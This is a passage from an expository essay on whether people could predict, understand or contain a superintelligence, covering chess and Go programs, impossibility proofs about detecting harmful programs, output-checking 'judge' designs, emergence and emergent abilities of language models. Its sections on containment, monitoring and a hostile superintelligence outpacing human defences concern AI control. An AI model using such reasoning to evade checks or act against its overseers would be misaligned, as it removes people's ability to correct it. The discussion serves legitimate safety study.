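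*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, uses the chess program Stockfish as an example. An ordinary player cannot predict its moves but can easily predict that it will win. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly expect that as AI systems that act in the world become more intelligent, it will become harder to predict exactly what they do and easier to predict that they will achieve their goals.

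Arbital shows how unusual this kind of knowledge is by comparing Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in a 1997 match, with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Before each move, a human opponent estimates the probability that Deep Blue would make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks its move at random with those probabilities. Her forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both programs, yet she expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

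If Deep Blue plays a move that a human player thought unlikely, she suspects that it has found something she missed, and she becomes less hopeful. If RandomBlue does the same, it has probably blundered. A being with unlimited powers of calculation would have no separate beliefs about the result, because it could derive the result from its beliefs about the moves. A person cannot work out every possible game, so she can know things about the result that she could not derive from her beliefs about single moves.

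The fourth premise of the strong emergence argument is that humans can analyse things only by reducing them to their parts. Someone can expect Deep Blue to win without tracing its circuits or calculations, because she knows what its programmers built it to do and how well it has played before. Her expectation is a prediction rather than an analysis, so it does not refute the premise, but it shows that people can know something important about a system without reducing it to its parts.

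Chess is a favourable example, because everyone knows what counts as winning and neither side can change the rules. The argument does not apply to very simple games such as noughts and crosses, where people already know the best play, so no opponent can surprise them by playing better. It may also be weaker outside games. In a LessWrong discussion, *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, one participant pointed out that people act under great uncertainty in a chaotic world. A meteorologist knows far more about the weather than the rest of us but would struggle to predict it any better a year ahead. The participant inferred that greater intelligence might give an advantage only on average and over a long time, and might not decide a single contest, even one for control of the world.

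This is a good reason not to be certain that a superintelligence would win any given contest. It is a weaker reason when the contest is long, because an agent that can observe events and change its plans does not need to foresee them all. The driver in Yudkowsky's example can reach the airport without knowing in advance which roads will be closed.

### Describing a mind unlike ours

Predicting how a superintelligence would think is harder than predicting what it would achieve. In *Satori Before Singularity* (2012), Murray Shanahan, who studies AI and cognition at Imperial College London, considers an AI that nobody could produce merely by making a human-level AI faster, larger or more numerous. He begins with the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could talk, we would not understand it. Wittgenstein's point was that understanding depends on a shared way of life, and an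 AI of this kind would share even less with us than a lion does.

Shanahan nevertheless describes one such mind, by identifying a human limitation and imagining a mind without it. Adults distinguish how things seem from how they are, and some wonder, as Descartes did, whether everything they perceive is an illusion. Descartes answered that he at least must exist, since he was thinking. In Shanahan's view, this line of thought leads people to picture the self as cut off from the world, and then to argue endlessly about how mind relates to matter. McGinn had attributed our failure to settle that question to our inability to form the necessary concepts, whereas Shanahan attributes it to a habit of thought that evolved because it helps animals survive.

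An AI need not have this habit. Adapting an idea from the philosopher John Campbell, Shanahan imagines a society of AIs that regularly split and merge but remain stable in between for long enough to think connected thoughts. They could investigate the world together. If one of them wondered whether everything was an illusion, it would conclude only that "there is thought", without inferring a self that has the thought. A person uploading her mind to a computer would want to know whether she would survive, but for these beings the question would lose its importance. Shanahan adds that they might not want to create more intelligent successors, in which case the intelligence explosion would stop with them.

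Shanahan describes a very unfamiliar mind in detail, and takes up a question Vinge raised in 1993 and left unanswered, about what happens when parts of a self can merge or be copied. But he works from ideas that people already have, mainly Wittgenstein's later philosophy and Buddhist thought, and arrives at the new mind by removing something from a human one. A mind with an ability that humans lack would be harder to describe. He also suggests that any mind strictly superior to ours would have to be of this kind, which depends on a speculative claim about how creative minds must be organised. At the end of the paper he accepts that we may lack the concepts to comprehend all the alternatives.

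In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel call an intelligence "familiar" to the degree that it thinks as we do. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's, and an AI's is stranger than either because an AI is not an organism and did not evolve. An AI can also produce familiar results by strange methods. Image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures, usually choose the labels people would, but altering a picture in ways too subtle for anyone to see can make them mislabel it.

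Critics took such mistakes as proof that the classifiers had not learned the real concepts. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the classifiers were responding consistently to patterns in the images that people do not notice. Nobody could have learned this by looking at the images, but researchers could establish it by experimenting on the classifiers.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn that the stranger an intelligence is, the more easily people may fail to appreciate what it is doing. Uneven ability also weakens the chess argument, because a mind that excels at one task may fail at a similar one. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes a position in which White's extra pieces can achieve nothing, so a human player can easily see that the game is a draw. Stockfish rates the position as winning for White until its search reaches the point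 where the rules make it a draw. People who understand this position better than Stockfish would still lose an ordinary game against it, so an AI with obvious weaknesses could also be dangerous.

### A proof that prediction must fail

Some writers argue that people could not predict a superintelligence even if they knew its goals. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) gives a short proof. Suppose a person could predict all of a superintelligence's decisions. That person could make the same decisions, and so would be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so nobody can predict them all.

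The argument works well for chess, since anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue. But it only rules out predicting every decision, and a person could still predict many of them. For example, anyone can predict that a superintelligence trying to answer correctly will say that two and two make four. A person could also predict its decisions by running an exact copy of the program on the same inputs, without becoming more intelligent.

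Yampolskiy accepts most of the claims that support the middle position. He denies only that people can predict a superintelligence's specific actions "precisely and consistently". He accepts that they can do better than chance and can often foresee the overall outcome. He also expects all sufficiently intelligent agents to share certain intermediate goals. He concludes that AI can never be completely safe but that people can make it safer.

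The proof does not establish the first part of this conclusion, because a guarantee does not always require a prediction. Nobody can predict all of Stockfish's moves, but its programmers can be certain that it will never move a bishop like a knight if it chooses only from a correct list of legal moves.

### Why no program can detect every harmful program

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, present a more formidable objection to the hope for guarantees. They ask whether any program could examine another program and its input and always determine correctly whether running it would harm people. Suppose such a program exists, and call it Harm. They then define a second program, HaltHarm, which takes any program T and any input I and does two things in order:

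1. It runs T on I, isolated from the outside world.
2. If T finishes, it carries out an action that harms people.

T cannot affect anything outside while it runs, so HaltHarm harms people if and only if T halts. To determine whether HaltHarm is harmful, Harm would have to determine whether T halts. If it could do this for every T and I, it would solve the halting problem, so Harm cannot exist. For instance, if T is the program that searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, Harm could not classify HaltHarm correctly without settling the conjecture.

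To apply this to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it could run any program on any input and could take harmful actions. They conclude that no program could contain it by stopping it whenever it would do harm and letting it run otherwise. They also cite Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide in general whether other programs behave in a given way, and suggest that we might therefore not even know when a superintelligence had arrived. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) similarly uses theorems by Gödel and Turing to argue that any sufficiently powerful AI will be irreducible and unpredictable.

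### All programs and particular programs

The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues is correct, but it shows only that no single procedure can be right about every program. People can still be right about a particular program. For example, they can see that a program that prints "Hello, world!" and stops will not hurt anyone.

Alfonseca and colleagues argued that even tiny programs are hard to judge, since about forty Turing machines with five states seemed to run for ever but nobody had proved it. They reasoned that a superintelligence would be harder still. An online collaboration has since settled all of these cases. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how the contributors, most of whom had no academic post, determined which of 181,385,789 machines halt.

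No single method could work for all possible machines, so the contributors wrote a series of programs that each decided a large family of them. The remaining thirteen machines needed individual proofs. One of these machines runs for more than 10⁵¹ steps before it enters an endless loop. In 1990, one specialist had predicted that nobody would ever prove the result, but a proof-checking program verified all of it.

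The next case already looks much harder, because some machines with six states pose open problems that Blanchard and colleagues believe to be mathematically difficult. One machine with 748 states halts only if the standard axioms of mathematics lead to a contradiction. If they do not, it runs for ever, but by another of Gödel's theorems nobody can prove this from those axioms. So even some particular programs are beyond the usual methods of proof. But mathematicians designed the 748-state machine to have this property, and engineers can instead design programs that they can prove things about.

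Alfonseca and colleagues considered this reply and accepted that engineers verify restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains. But they thought that a superintelligence able to help with epidemics or climate change could not be restricted in this way, because it would use a general-purpose programming language and take in the state of the world. This conclusion does not follow from their theorem. The language a program is written in does not determine what the program does. For example, a program that only prints "Hello, world!" can be written in a general-purpose language.

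Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no procedure can judge an arbitrary AI and propose building AI from components with proven properties. For example, a neural network with a fixed number of layers performs a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input, so it always halts. A second program, the "judge", can then check each output before it takes effect and replace any it rejects with an acceptable default, so the complete system never produces a rejected output, whatever the network has learned.

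Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the judge is then difficult to write. Whether an output is harmful often depends on what happens afterwards. A judge can check that the design for a new drug contains no banned ingredient, but it may be unable to predict whether the drug will cause cancer in twenty years. Their proposal therefore guarantees only as much safety as people know how to specify and test. Alfonseca and colleagues note that people run billions of programs without proof of safety and are confident enough in them for practical purposes. They doubt whether anyone could be equally confident about a superintelligence, but recognise that their theorem does not settle this.

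### Checking an answer without understanding it

People who cannot follow how a superintelligence found an answer may still be able to check it. For example, a puzzle might have 300 switches and a list of 1,000 rules. Each rule gives positions for three switches and is satisfied if at least one of those switches is in its given position. Nobody could find a setting that satisfies every rule by trying them all, because there are far too many. But anyone who is given a setting can check it with at most 3,000 comparisons. There are better ways to search, but nobody has found one that is fast for every such list. Whether one exists is the P versus NP problem, which is still unsolved.

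The advantage disappears if no setting works, because there may be no short way to demonstrate that. Many safety questions are of this kind. Someone who believes that a machine can cause a disaster may be able to describe how, and engineers can check the description. Showing that it never will requires ruling out every possible way, and there may be no short proof.

Checking can require even less understanding when the answer comes with a complete mathematical proof. Such a proof consists of small steps, each following from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a simple program can check them all. According to Xu Yue's Chinese news report *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (2026), the first version of the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis was "completely unreadable" to Russell Impagliazzo, who helped propose the hypothesis, although a computer had verified the result.

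A person who relies on such a check knows that a statement is true without knowing why, but she must still understand the statement to know what the program has confirmed. Most important decisions do not come with a proof. People can sometimes test an answer by trying it, but a government that did this with a superintelligence's plan for reorganising the economy might be unable to reverse the plan if it failed.

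### What this means for catastrophic risk

Bostrom had a practical reason for rejecting the claim that we can know nothing about the world after a superintelligence. If nobody could foresee any effects of present actions on that world, nobody would have a reason to try to improve it. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher who also commented on Vinge's ideas in 1998, complained that many discussions ended as soon as somebody said we cannot predict anything after the singularity, much as some religious believers end an inquiry by appealing to the will of God. He thought this also made people feel helpless.

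Precautions require much less than full understanding. Engineers cannot predict when an earthquake will strike, but they know enough to reinforce buildings. Similarly, people who expect a superintelligence to achieve its goals have a reason to get those goals right before they build it, even if they cannot imagine how it would achieve them. The theorem about harmful programs rules out a general test that would eliminate all risk, but people routinely reduce risks they cannot eliminate.

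Being able to understand an invention is much less useful to those it is used against. In the online discussion of Manheim's question about works of genius, one participant suggested that a good teacher could explain a nuclear bomb to someone from the sixteenth century. But that possibility would make no difference to the outcome of a war between sixteenth-century Britain and the present-day United States. The British could not have foreseen the bomb, and their enemies would have no reason to teach them about it. Even if Deutsch is right that people could understand any weapon a superintelligence invented, they would need time to learn how it worked and then to build a defence, and a hostile superintelligence might not give them that time.

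## Whether a machine intelligence could be strongly emergent

The strong emergence argument depends on how a superintelligence's mind arises from its components, unlike the view that people would partly understand a superintelligence. The argument requires both that such a mind would be strongly emergent and that nobody could comprehend a strongly emergent mind. It is doubtful whether strong emergence applies at all to a superintelligence that runs on digital computers.

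### What follows from a program and its inputs

A digital computer holds a definite pattern of ones and zeros at each tick of its clock. Its circuits combine that pattern with any new input to produce the next one. Someone who knew the circuits, the program and all the inputs could therefore work out every later state, given enough time.

Language models seem less rigid because they can answer the same question in different ways. A model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and the program then uses a random number to choose one. Suppose the model gives "tea" a probability of 0.6, "coffee" 0.3 and "milk" 0.1. The program draws a number between 0 and 1. It picks "tea" if the number is below 0.6, "coffee" if it is between 0.6 and 0.9, and "milk" otherwise. It picks "coffee" every time it draws 0.72.

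Most programs calculate their random numbers from a starting value by a fixed rule. A few take them from a physical source such as radioactive decay, and nobody could deduce those numbers in advance. But this unpredictability comes from a single component, so it is not an example of a whole having properties that its parts cannot explain.

In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, the philosopher Vladimír Havlík accepts that a trained network with fixed settings gives the same output for the same input. He also cites a study in which changing one of a network's starting values by about 0.0000000001 altered the result of training as much as choosing all the starting values afresh. This sensitivity makes prediction much harder. But a computer stores each number to a limited number of digits, so somebody who knew all the digits, and the order in which the chips rounded them, could still repeat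 the calculation exactly.

Havlík argues that nobody can infer a network's future abilities from the behaviour of its artificial neurons without running the training. He compares networks in this respect to systems like the Game of Life, which Bedau calls weakly emergent. In his 1990 note, Chalmers also grouped simple neural networks with the Game of Life, as systems whose surprising behaviour is deducible in principle, "perhaps with great difficulty".

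### Consciousness as the exception

Chalmers considers consciousness the one clear case of strong emergence, and it could also occur in a machine. If a superintelligence were conscious, and if he is right that nobody can deduce experience from physical facts, nobody could learn from studying its circuits what its experience was like, or even that it had any. But Chalmers also argues that a being with unlimited powers of calculation, given all the facts about physics and consciousness, could deduce everything else, including biology and economics.

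If only consciousness is strongly emergent, much less is beyond human understanding than the strong emergence argument needs. Suppose two data centres run the same program on the same inputs, but only one is conscious because their chips contain different materials. As long as consciousness does not affect the circuits, both will produce the same words and an engineer can explain those words in the same way, so only the experience would be beyond us. The machine's level of intelligence would also be irrelevant, because if mice are conscious, their experience is as strongly emergent on this view as a superintelligence's would be.

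A defender might reply that people need certain experiences to grasp certain ideas. Someone blind from birth may not fully grasp what others mean by "red", and a superintelligence might have many concepts that depend on experiences humans lack. That would limit which of its ideas we could understand. But the limit would not extend to a proof or the design of a drug, since neither depends on how anything feels.

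The limit would reach further if consciousness changed what the circuits did. Chalmers finds this coherent, but digital chips are an unpromising place to look for it. Their designers leave a gap between the voltages that count as 0 and those that count as 1, so small disturbances make no difference. To change a machine's decisions, consciousness would have to flip some of its bits, and engineers could detect this by checking individual steps against the circuit's specification. Bits do flip occasionally, sometimes because of cosmic rays, but there is no sign that intelligent programs have more of these errors than other programs. A superintelligence that grew out of living brains would lack this protection against small disturbances, but any emergent force in its neurons would presumably act in ours as well.

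### Programs that control electrons

Ellis and Drossel (2019) claim in *How Downwards Causation Occurs in Digital Computers* that strong emergence already occurs in ordinary computers. One of their examples is Bubblesort, a program that goes through a list repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, until the list is sorted. If a programmer reverses one comparison sign, the program sorts the list in descending order, and different transistors switch on.

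The physicists Ellis and Drossel infer that the program, which is abstract, controls the electrons, which is a kind of downward causation. They add that the same program can be written in many languages and run on many kinds of chip, and that no law of physics necessarily produces the logic of Bubblesort.

But they also accept that once a program and all its data are in memory, everything the computer does afterwards can be deduced from them. In their view, deduction fails earlier, because nobody could tell from an empty computer which program someone will load. It also fails for a system that lands aircraft, because the system keeps receiving wind readings that nobody could have deduced from its circuits.

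All this is true, but only because the description leaves out everything outside the computer. A description that covered the programmer's fingers and the air around the aircraft would include the missing facts. A reviewer of Ellis and Drossel's paper made a similar objection, that every input comes with its own physical processes. They agreed, but replied that the program's logic determines which physical processes take place. Their reply gives a reason to call the program a cause, but it does not show that the program's effects are impossible to deduce from the complete physical facts.

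Defining "strong emergence" so that it includes Bubblesort would not help to show that a superintelligence is incomprehensible, even if everyone adopted the definition. Students learn Bubblesort in introductory programming courses, and they understand it far better as a program than they would as a flow of electrons. *Quantum physics, digital computers, and life from a holistic perspective* (2024) gives a similar example from biology, the beating heart. The heart's contractions alter the electrical activity that causes them, and physiologists can study the effects in both directions.

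### Kim's and Hossenfelder's objections

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim doubted that a strongly emergent property could have any effects of its own. Consider a pain that makes someone pull a hand away from a stove. A pattern of firing neurons underlies the pain, and that pattern seems to be enough to make the muscles contract, so the pain seems to add nothing. If the pain is the firing, it is not strongly emergent. If the two are separate and each is enough, every such movement has two complete causes, which would be an unlikely coincidence. And if the firing is not enough without the pain, then physics has left out something that moves muscles, and someone should be able to find where the physical causes fall short.

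Philosophers call Kim's argument the causal exclusion argument. Ellis and Drossel answer that it ignores how the physical state came to carry out a particular program. But Kim could accept that history, because physical causes also moved the programmer's fingers. His argument leaves room only for emergent properties that have no effects. He eventually accepted some of these, when he concluded that the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks, resist reduction.

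In *What is emergence?* (2020), the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder writes that weak emergence is the only kind known in physics. It makes no sense to speak of the conductivity of a single electron, but the conductivity of a metal follows from how its electrons and atoms interact. The standard model, the accepted theory of particles, applies to them in any number and arrangement. A large object that did something the theory does not imply would therefore contradict an enormous amount of evidence. A reader objected that nobody has a theory of high-temperature superconductivity, in which certain materials conduct electricity without resistance. Hossenfelder replied that this behaviour can follow from the standard model even though nobody can do the calculation.

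Ellis and Drossel quote the physicist Leggett, who was much less impressed by such derivations. He knew of nobody who had come close to deriving even Ohm's law, which relates voltage to current, without extra assumptions that physicists would have been unlikely to make unless they already knew the answer. Hossenfelder herself accepts that strong emergence is logically possible. In *The Case for Strong Emergence* (2019), a year before her post, she reported finding a gap in the argument that the laws of particles determine what people do.

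Leggett's point shows how little physicists have derived, but it is not an example of anything departing from the particles' laws. A computer chip is especially unlikely to depart from them, since engineers designed it using what they know of those laws. Kim's and Hossenfelder's objections both concern emergent properties that change how particles behave. The objections would not apply to an experience that accompanied the particles without affecting them, but such an experience could not affect anything the machine said or did.

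### Understanding what nobody can reduce

If a superintelligence were strongly emergent in every respect, then by definition no reasoner, including the superintelligence itself, could deduce what it thinks from truths about its parts. A dog's inability to follow *Hamlet* is a different kind of limit, because humans can follow the play. Strong emergence would restrict every mind equally, so it cannot explain a limit that applies only to humans.

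A defender can answer that the superintelligence does not need to deduce its thoughts, because it has them, just as people know they have a headache without looking at a brain scan. This would give the superintelligence an advantage over us, but each of us has the same advantage over everyone else, and we largely make up for it by talking. If the superintelligence explained an idea and we still could not grasp it, the cause would have to lie in the idea or in us. Knowing that the idea does not reduce to circuits would not tell us what the cause was.

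People also understand many things through laws at the level where those things occur. In 1662 Robert Boyle reported that halving the volume of a gas doubles its pressure. Physicists took about two centuries to agree that moving molecules explain this, and in the meantime engineers used the law to design pumps and steam engines. Even reductionists rely on such laws. Luu and Meissner (2019), who argue for weak emergence, give the example of atomic nuclei, which physicists can describe without following the quarks inside.

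This answer is less convincing if only one superintelligence exists. Boyle could repeat his experiments, but a single superintelligence might change too quickly for anyone to find a lasting pattern. Historians have a similar difficulty with the French Revolution. A digital mind would be easier to study than a revolution, though, because its operators could save it, copy it and ask each copy a different question, at least while they still controlled it.

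Failing to predict such a system would also be poor evidence that it was strongly emergent. The philosopher Simon Lohse examined three arguments that social phenomena are strongly emergent because nobody could predict them even in principle. He found that none succeeds when checked against what social scientists do.

The defender might say instead that the laws of a superintelligence's thought would involve concepts no human could form. This is possible, but it repeats the claim of cognitive closure, and the problem would be just as serious if the superintelligence were fully reducible to its circuits.

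Human minds provide a more direct test. If Chalmers is right, human consciousness is strongly emergent from neurons, yet people understand one another fairly well. Someone who sees a neighbour running towards a bus stop knows what the neighbour wants and can guess what will happen if the bus pulls away. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, the complexity researchers David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell call this everyday psychology a successful "effective theory", meaning a higher-level description that predicts well without the details underneath. They add that people teach each other mathematics by drawing a few figures or manipulating symbols, without sharing the strengths of the connections between their neurons.

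A fair reply is that people manage this because they are alike. Anyone can guess how a neighbour who misses the bus will feel by imagining missing it themselves. This would be much harder with minds that split and merge, like the ones Shanahan described. That is a good reason to expect a superintelligence to be hard to understand, but the difficulty comes from how different its mind is from ours. Two weakly emergent minds could differ just as much, and a strongly emergent mind might be much like ours.

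### The retreat to computational irreducibility

Someone who gives up on strong emergence can still make the more modest claim that everything a superintelligence does may follow from its program, but that there may be no way to find out what it will do except by running it. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no shortcut predicts its outcome faster than running it step by step.

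Wolfram developed the idea with rows of black and white squares in which each row determines the next. Under one simple rule, Rule 110, a square will be black in the next row if it or its right-hand neighbour is black now, unless it and both its neighbours are black. The result mixes regular and irregular patterns, and Matthew Cook has shown that with a suitable first row it can carry out any computation. Wolfram believes that there is no faster way to predict what systems of this kind will do than to work through every step.

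A system can look irregular and still be predictable without working through every step. Under Rule 90, a square becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. If the first row is random, all the later rows look random too. Yet anyone can calculate the row 1,024 steps ahead without calculating the rows in between, because a square will then be black if exactly one of the two squares 1,024 places to its left and right is black now.

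Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, accepts for the sake of argument that some processes are irreducible and asks how much unpredictability this guarantees. He notes that Wolfram does not prove his claim or make clear what counts as a step. One way to make the claim precise is to base it on the halting problem, but the halting problem rules out only a single method that works in every case, whether for predicting processes or for detecting harmful programs.

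Another approach is to compare how quickly the work grows. Suppose a colony starts with one bacterium, every bacterium divides once per generation, and none dies. A program that adds the new bacteria one at a time needs 1,048,575 additions to find the size of the colony after 20 generations. Doubling the total 20 times gives the same answer, and so do five multiplications that go from 2 to 4, 16, 32, 1,024 and 1,048,576.

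On one definition, a process is irreducible if no other method of computing its outcome has a running time that grows more slowly, and if any rival method has to pass through roughly the same stages. Growth rates describe what happens as the number of generations increases without limit, so this definition doesn't rule out a faster method for a particular number of generations. A method with the same growth rate can be faster over a shorter run, and sometimes so can one with a higher rate.

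A third proposal is that exact prediction would take impossibly long, as it does for the hardest cases of the travelling salesman problem. But approximate answers to such problems are often easy to find. Tabatabaei Ghomi cites an experiment in which even an amoeba found reasonable ones. He also cites work by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who merged neighbouring squares into larger blocks and found that some irreducible patterns then followed simple rules. Rule 110, for example, can turn into Rule 0, under which every square is white from the second row on. This example is less encouraging because the merged pattern is easy to predict mainly for lack of detail.

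He argues more broadly that prediction comes in degrees. Weather forecasters measure the accuracy of their forecasts with the Brier score. For each day, they take the probability they gave to each outcome, subtract 1 if it happened or 0 if it did not, square the results and add them up. The score is the average over all days, so 0 is perfect and, with two possible outcomes, 2 is the worst.

Suppose it rains on ten days in a row, and two forecasters each predict rain on six of those days and sunshine on four. One is always 60 per cent confident and scores 0.48. The other is always 90 per cent confident and scores 0.66, because confident mistakes are penalised more heavily. Both scores are far from the worst possible, but neither is close to the perfect score of 0, which no real science ever reaches.

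Tabatabaei Ghomi concludes that irreducibility can't support a theory of emergence either. Bedau and others had hoped it would explain why some phenomena stay surprising however much science advances. If "unpredictable" means that nobody can make a perfect forecast, then every physical system is unpredictable, and calling one emergent doesn't distinguish it from the rest. If it means that nobody can make a useful forecast, an irreducible system may still be predictable.

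Useful forecasts of a superintelligence might not be available. Sometimes only an exact answer is useful, as when a thief needs the combination to a safe, and a superintelligence's plans might depend on such details. But an irreducible process is irreducible for a superintelligence too, so it would have no shortcut to predicting its own decisions. And people can understand the rules of a process without being able to foresee its outcome, as in the Game of Life.

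### The emergent abilities of language models

Present-day AI seems to offer more concrete evidence of emergence. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. Researchers could not have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. As Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell recount, a model with 6 billion adjustable numbers got 1 per cent of three-digit additions right and one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, but one with 175 billion got 80 per cent.

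Wei and colleagues describe a case that had misled experts. The Word in Context test measures whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, did no better than guessing, and its makers suspected that its design or training method was the cause. Google's PaLM, which had the same basic design but was about three times as large, later did better than guessing.

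Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that the jumps came from how researchers chose to score the models. Many tests give no credit for an answer that is nearly right. If a sum has a five-digit answer and mistakes in different digits are independent, steady progress on single digits produces a sudden rise in correct answers:

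| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all five right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 98% | 90% |

According to Quanta Magazine, when the three researchers scored addition digit by digit, the models improved gradually as they grew. Wei and colleagues had already raised the possibility that all-or-nothing scoring hid gradual improvement. On six of their tasks, small models assigned increasing probability to the right answer well before their scores began to rise. But they did not think scoring was the whole explanation, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tests, where partial credit is not an issue.

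Later work partly supports both sides. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes jumps that the scoring produces from those that occur when a new mechanism forms inside a model. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, conclude that the choice of measure explains only some of the reported jumps, since researchers have also found sharp changes with measures that give partial credit. They also describe small networks that learn a kind of clock arithmetic. Such a network only memorises its training examples for a long time, then quite suddenly begins to solve new ones. Measurements inside the network show that the mechanism for solving them had been forming gradually.

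In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced several jumps in ability to their causes. They trained models of five sizes ten times each, from different random starting values. In one task, a model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability it assigned to the correct number stayed close to zero for much of training and then rose sharply. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, and some of the smallest never learned it.

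The jump came when parts of the model called attention heads, which determine how much weight the model gives to each earlier word or symbol, settled into useful patterns. One head learned to look at the previous symbol, and another to find what had followed that symbol before. Baherwani and colleagues took a copy of the model saved just before the jump and gave its attention heads the patterns from just after it, and the copy gained most of the missing ability. If the ability had been strongly emergent, the model's parts could not have explained it in this way.

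The abilities in this dispute are therefore at most weakly emergent. Calling them emergent means they surprised people or nobody could have extrapolated them from smaller models. Such extrapolation may become possible, because Barez and colleagues report a method that uses small models to predict whether an ability will appear in models trained with up to four times as much computation.

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell think that neither surprise nor suddenness should count as emergence. A program may do nothing useful until somebody writes its last line, but nobody calls the completed program emergent for that reason. In their view, a system has emergent properties when it becomes possible to predict what it will do from a simpler description. For example, an engineer can describe flowing water by its pressure and total mass and ignore the individual molecules.

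They find the evidence for this in language models suggestive but incomplete. In one of the better cases, researchers trained a network only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello and found that it had formed an internal record of the board. Another study suggested that the record might be a large collection of separate rules of thumb.

On this definition, emergence makes a system easier to understand. A machine would be harder to understand if it had no simpler description and its behaviour depended on billions of numbers but not on any pattern among them. People might never understand such a machine, even though it would be completely reducible to its parts.

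## How well people have understood results found by machines

People may be able to learn ideas from a machine that nobody can analyse, just as pupils learn from teachers whose brains no scientist can explain in detail. Nobody can yet test this with a superintelligence, but programs have outdone every human expert in chess, Go and parts of mathematics, and people have tried to understand what those programs found.

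### Learning from chess and Go programs

DeepMind's program AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself, given only the rules. It soon played far better than any person. Because it had never seen a human game, it might have discovered things that no chess player knew. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for such discoveries and tried to teach them to four top grandmasters.

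Schut and colleagues began with positions in which AlphaZero had considered several lines of play and clearly preferred one. AlphaZero's neural network turns each position into a long list of numbers. They searched these numbers for patterns that were consistently stronger along the preferred line than along the rejected ones, and treated each pattern as a possible concept. They kept only the concepts that were both teachable and new. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained a weaker version of the program on positions that illustrated it and checked whether this version then chose better moves in other positions. A concept counted as new if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than it fitted games between people.

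The four grandmasters first looked for the best move in positions that illustrated a concept. They then saw what AlphaZero would have played, and finally tried fresh positions of the same kind. All four did better on the fresh positions than on the first ones. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may contain knowledge that people lack, but that this knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp".

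The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that people can understand some of what AlphaZero discovered. It tested four grandmasters, too few to tell how much of their improvement came from practice. They also saw only concepts that another program had already learned, so the study cannot show how much of what AlphaZero discovered is beyond human understanding.

Evidence from Go covers far more players under less controlled conditions. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used a superhuman program to estimate the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the program would have made. If the estimates were 52 per cent for the player's move and 55 per cent for the program's,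 the player's move was three percentage points worse.

By this measure, Scientific American reports, the quality of professional play stayed roughly level for 66 years. It began to rise after DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and several other leading players in 2017. Professionals also started to play moves that nobody had tried before, and did so earlier in the game. Such moves had, on average, been worse than familiar ones before AlphaGo, but afterwards they tended to be associated with better play.

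Players could have raised their scores without understanding anything new. A professional who memorised the openings a program plays most often would score well when a similar program graded her moves, even if she did not know why they were good. Memorising only helps so far in Go, because an opponent can leave a memorised sequence at almost any point, but we cannot tell from the figures whether players understood the moves or copied them.

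In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games of Go against a superhuman program, using a tactic that researchers had discovered by training a second program to find its weaknesses. He slowly surrounded one of the program's groups of stones while making threats elsewhere on the board, and it failed to defend the group in time. Pelrine played without a computer's help, so he must have understood the tactic well enough to adapt it to each game.

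### What a checked proof certifies

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede 2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had worked on the same problem, called this "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". Over the next eleven weeks AI systems settled several more questions that experts had failed to answer for decades. Mathematics should be easier to learn from than Go, where a strong move comes without a reason, because a theorem comes with a proof.

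Many of these proofs were in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A textbook may mention in passing that the sum of two even numbers is even. A formal version has to write the numbers as 2a and 2b, use the distributive law to turn 2a + 2b into 2(a + b), and conclude that the sum is twice a whole number. A small program called the kernel can check each step without information about why the numbers are being added.

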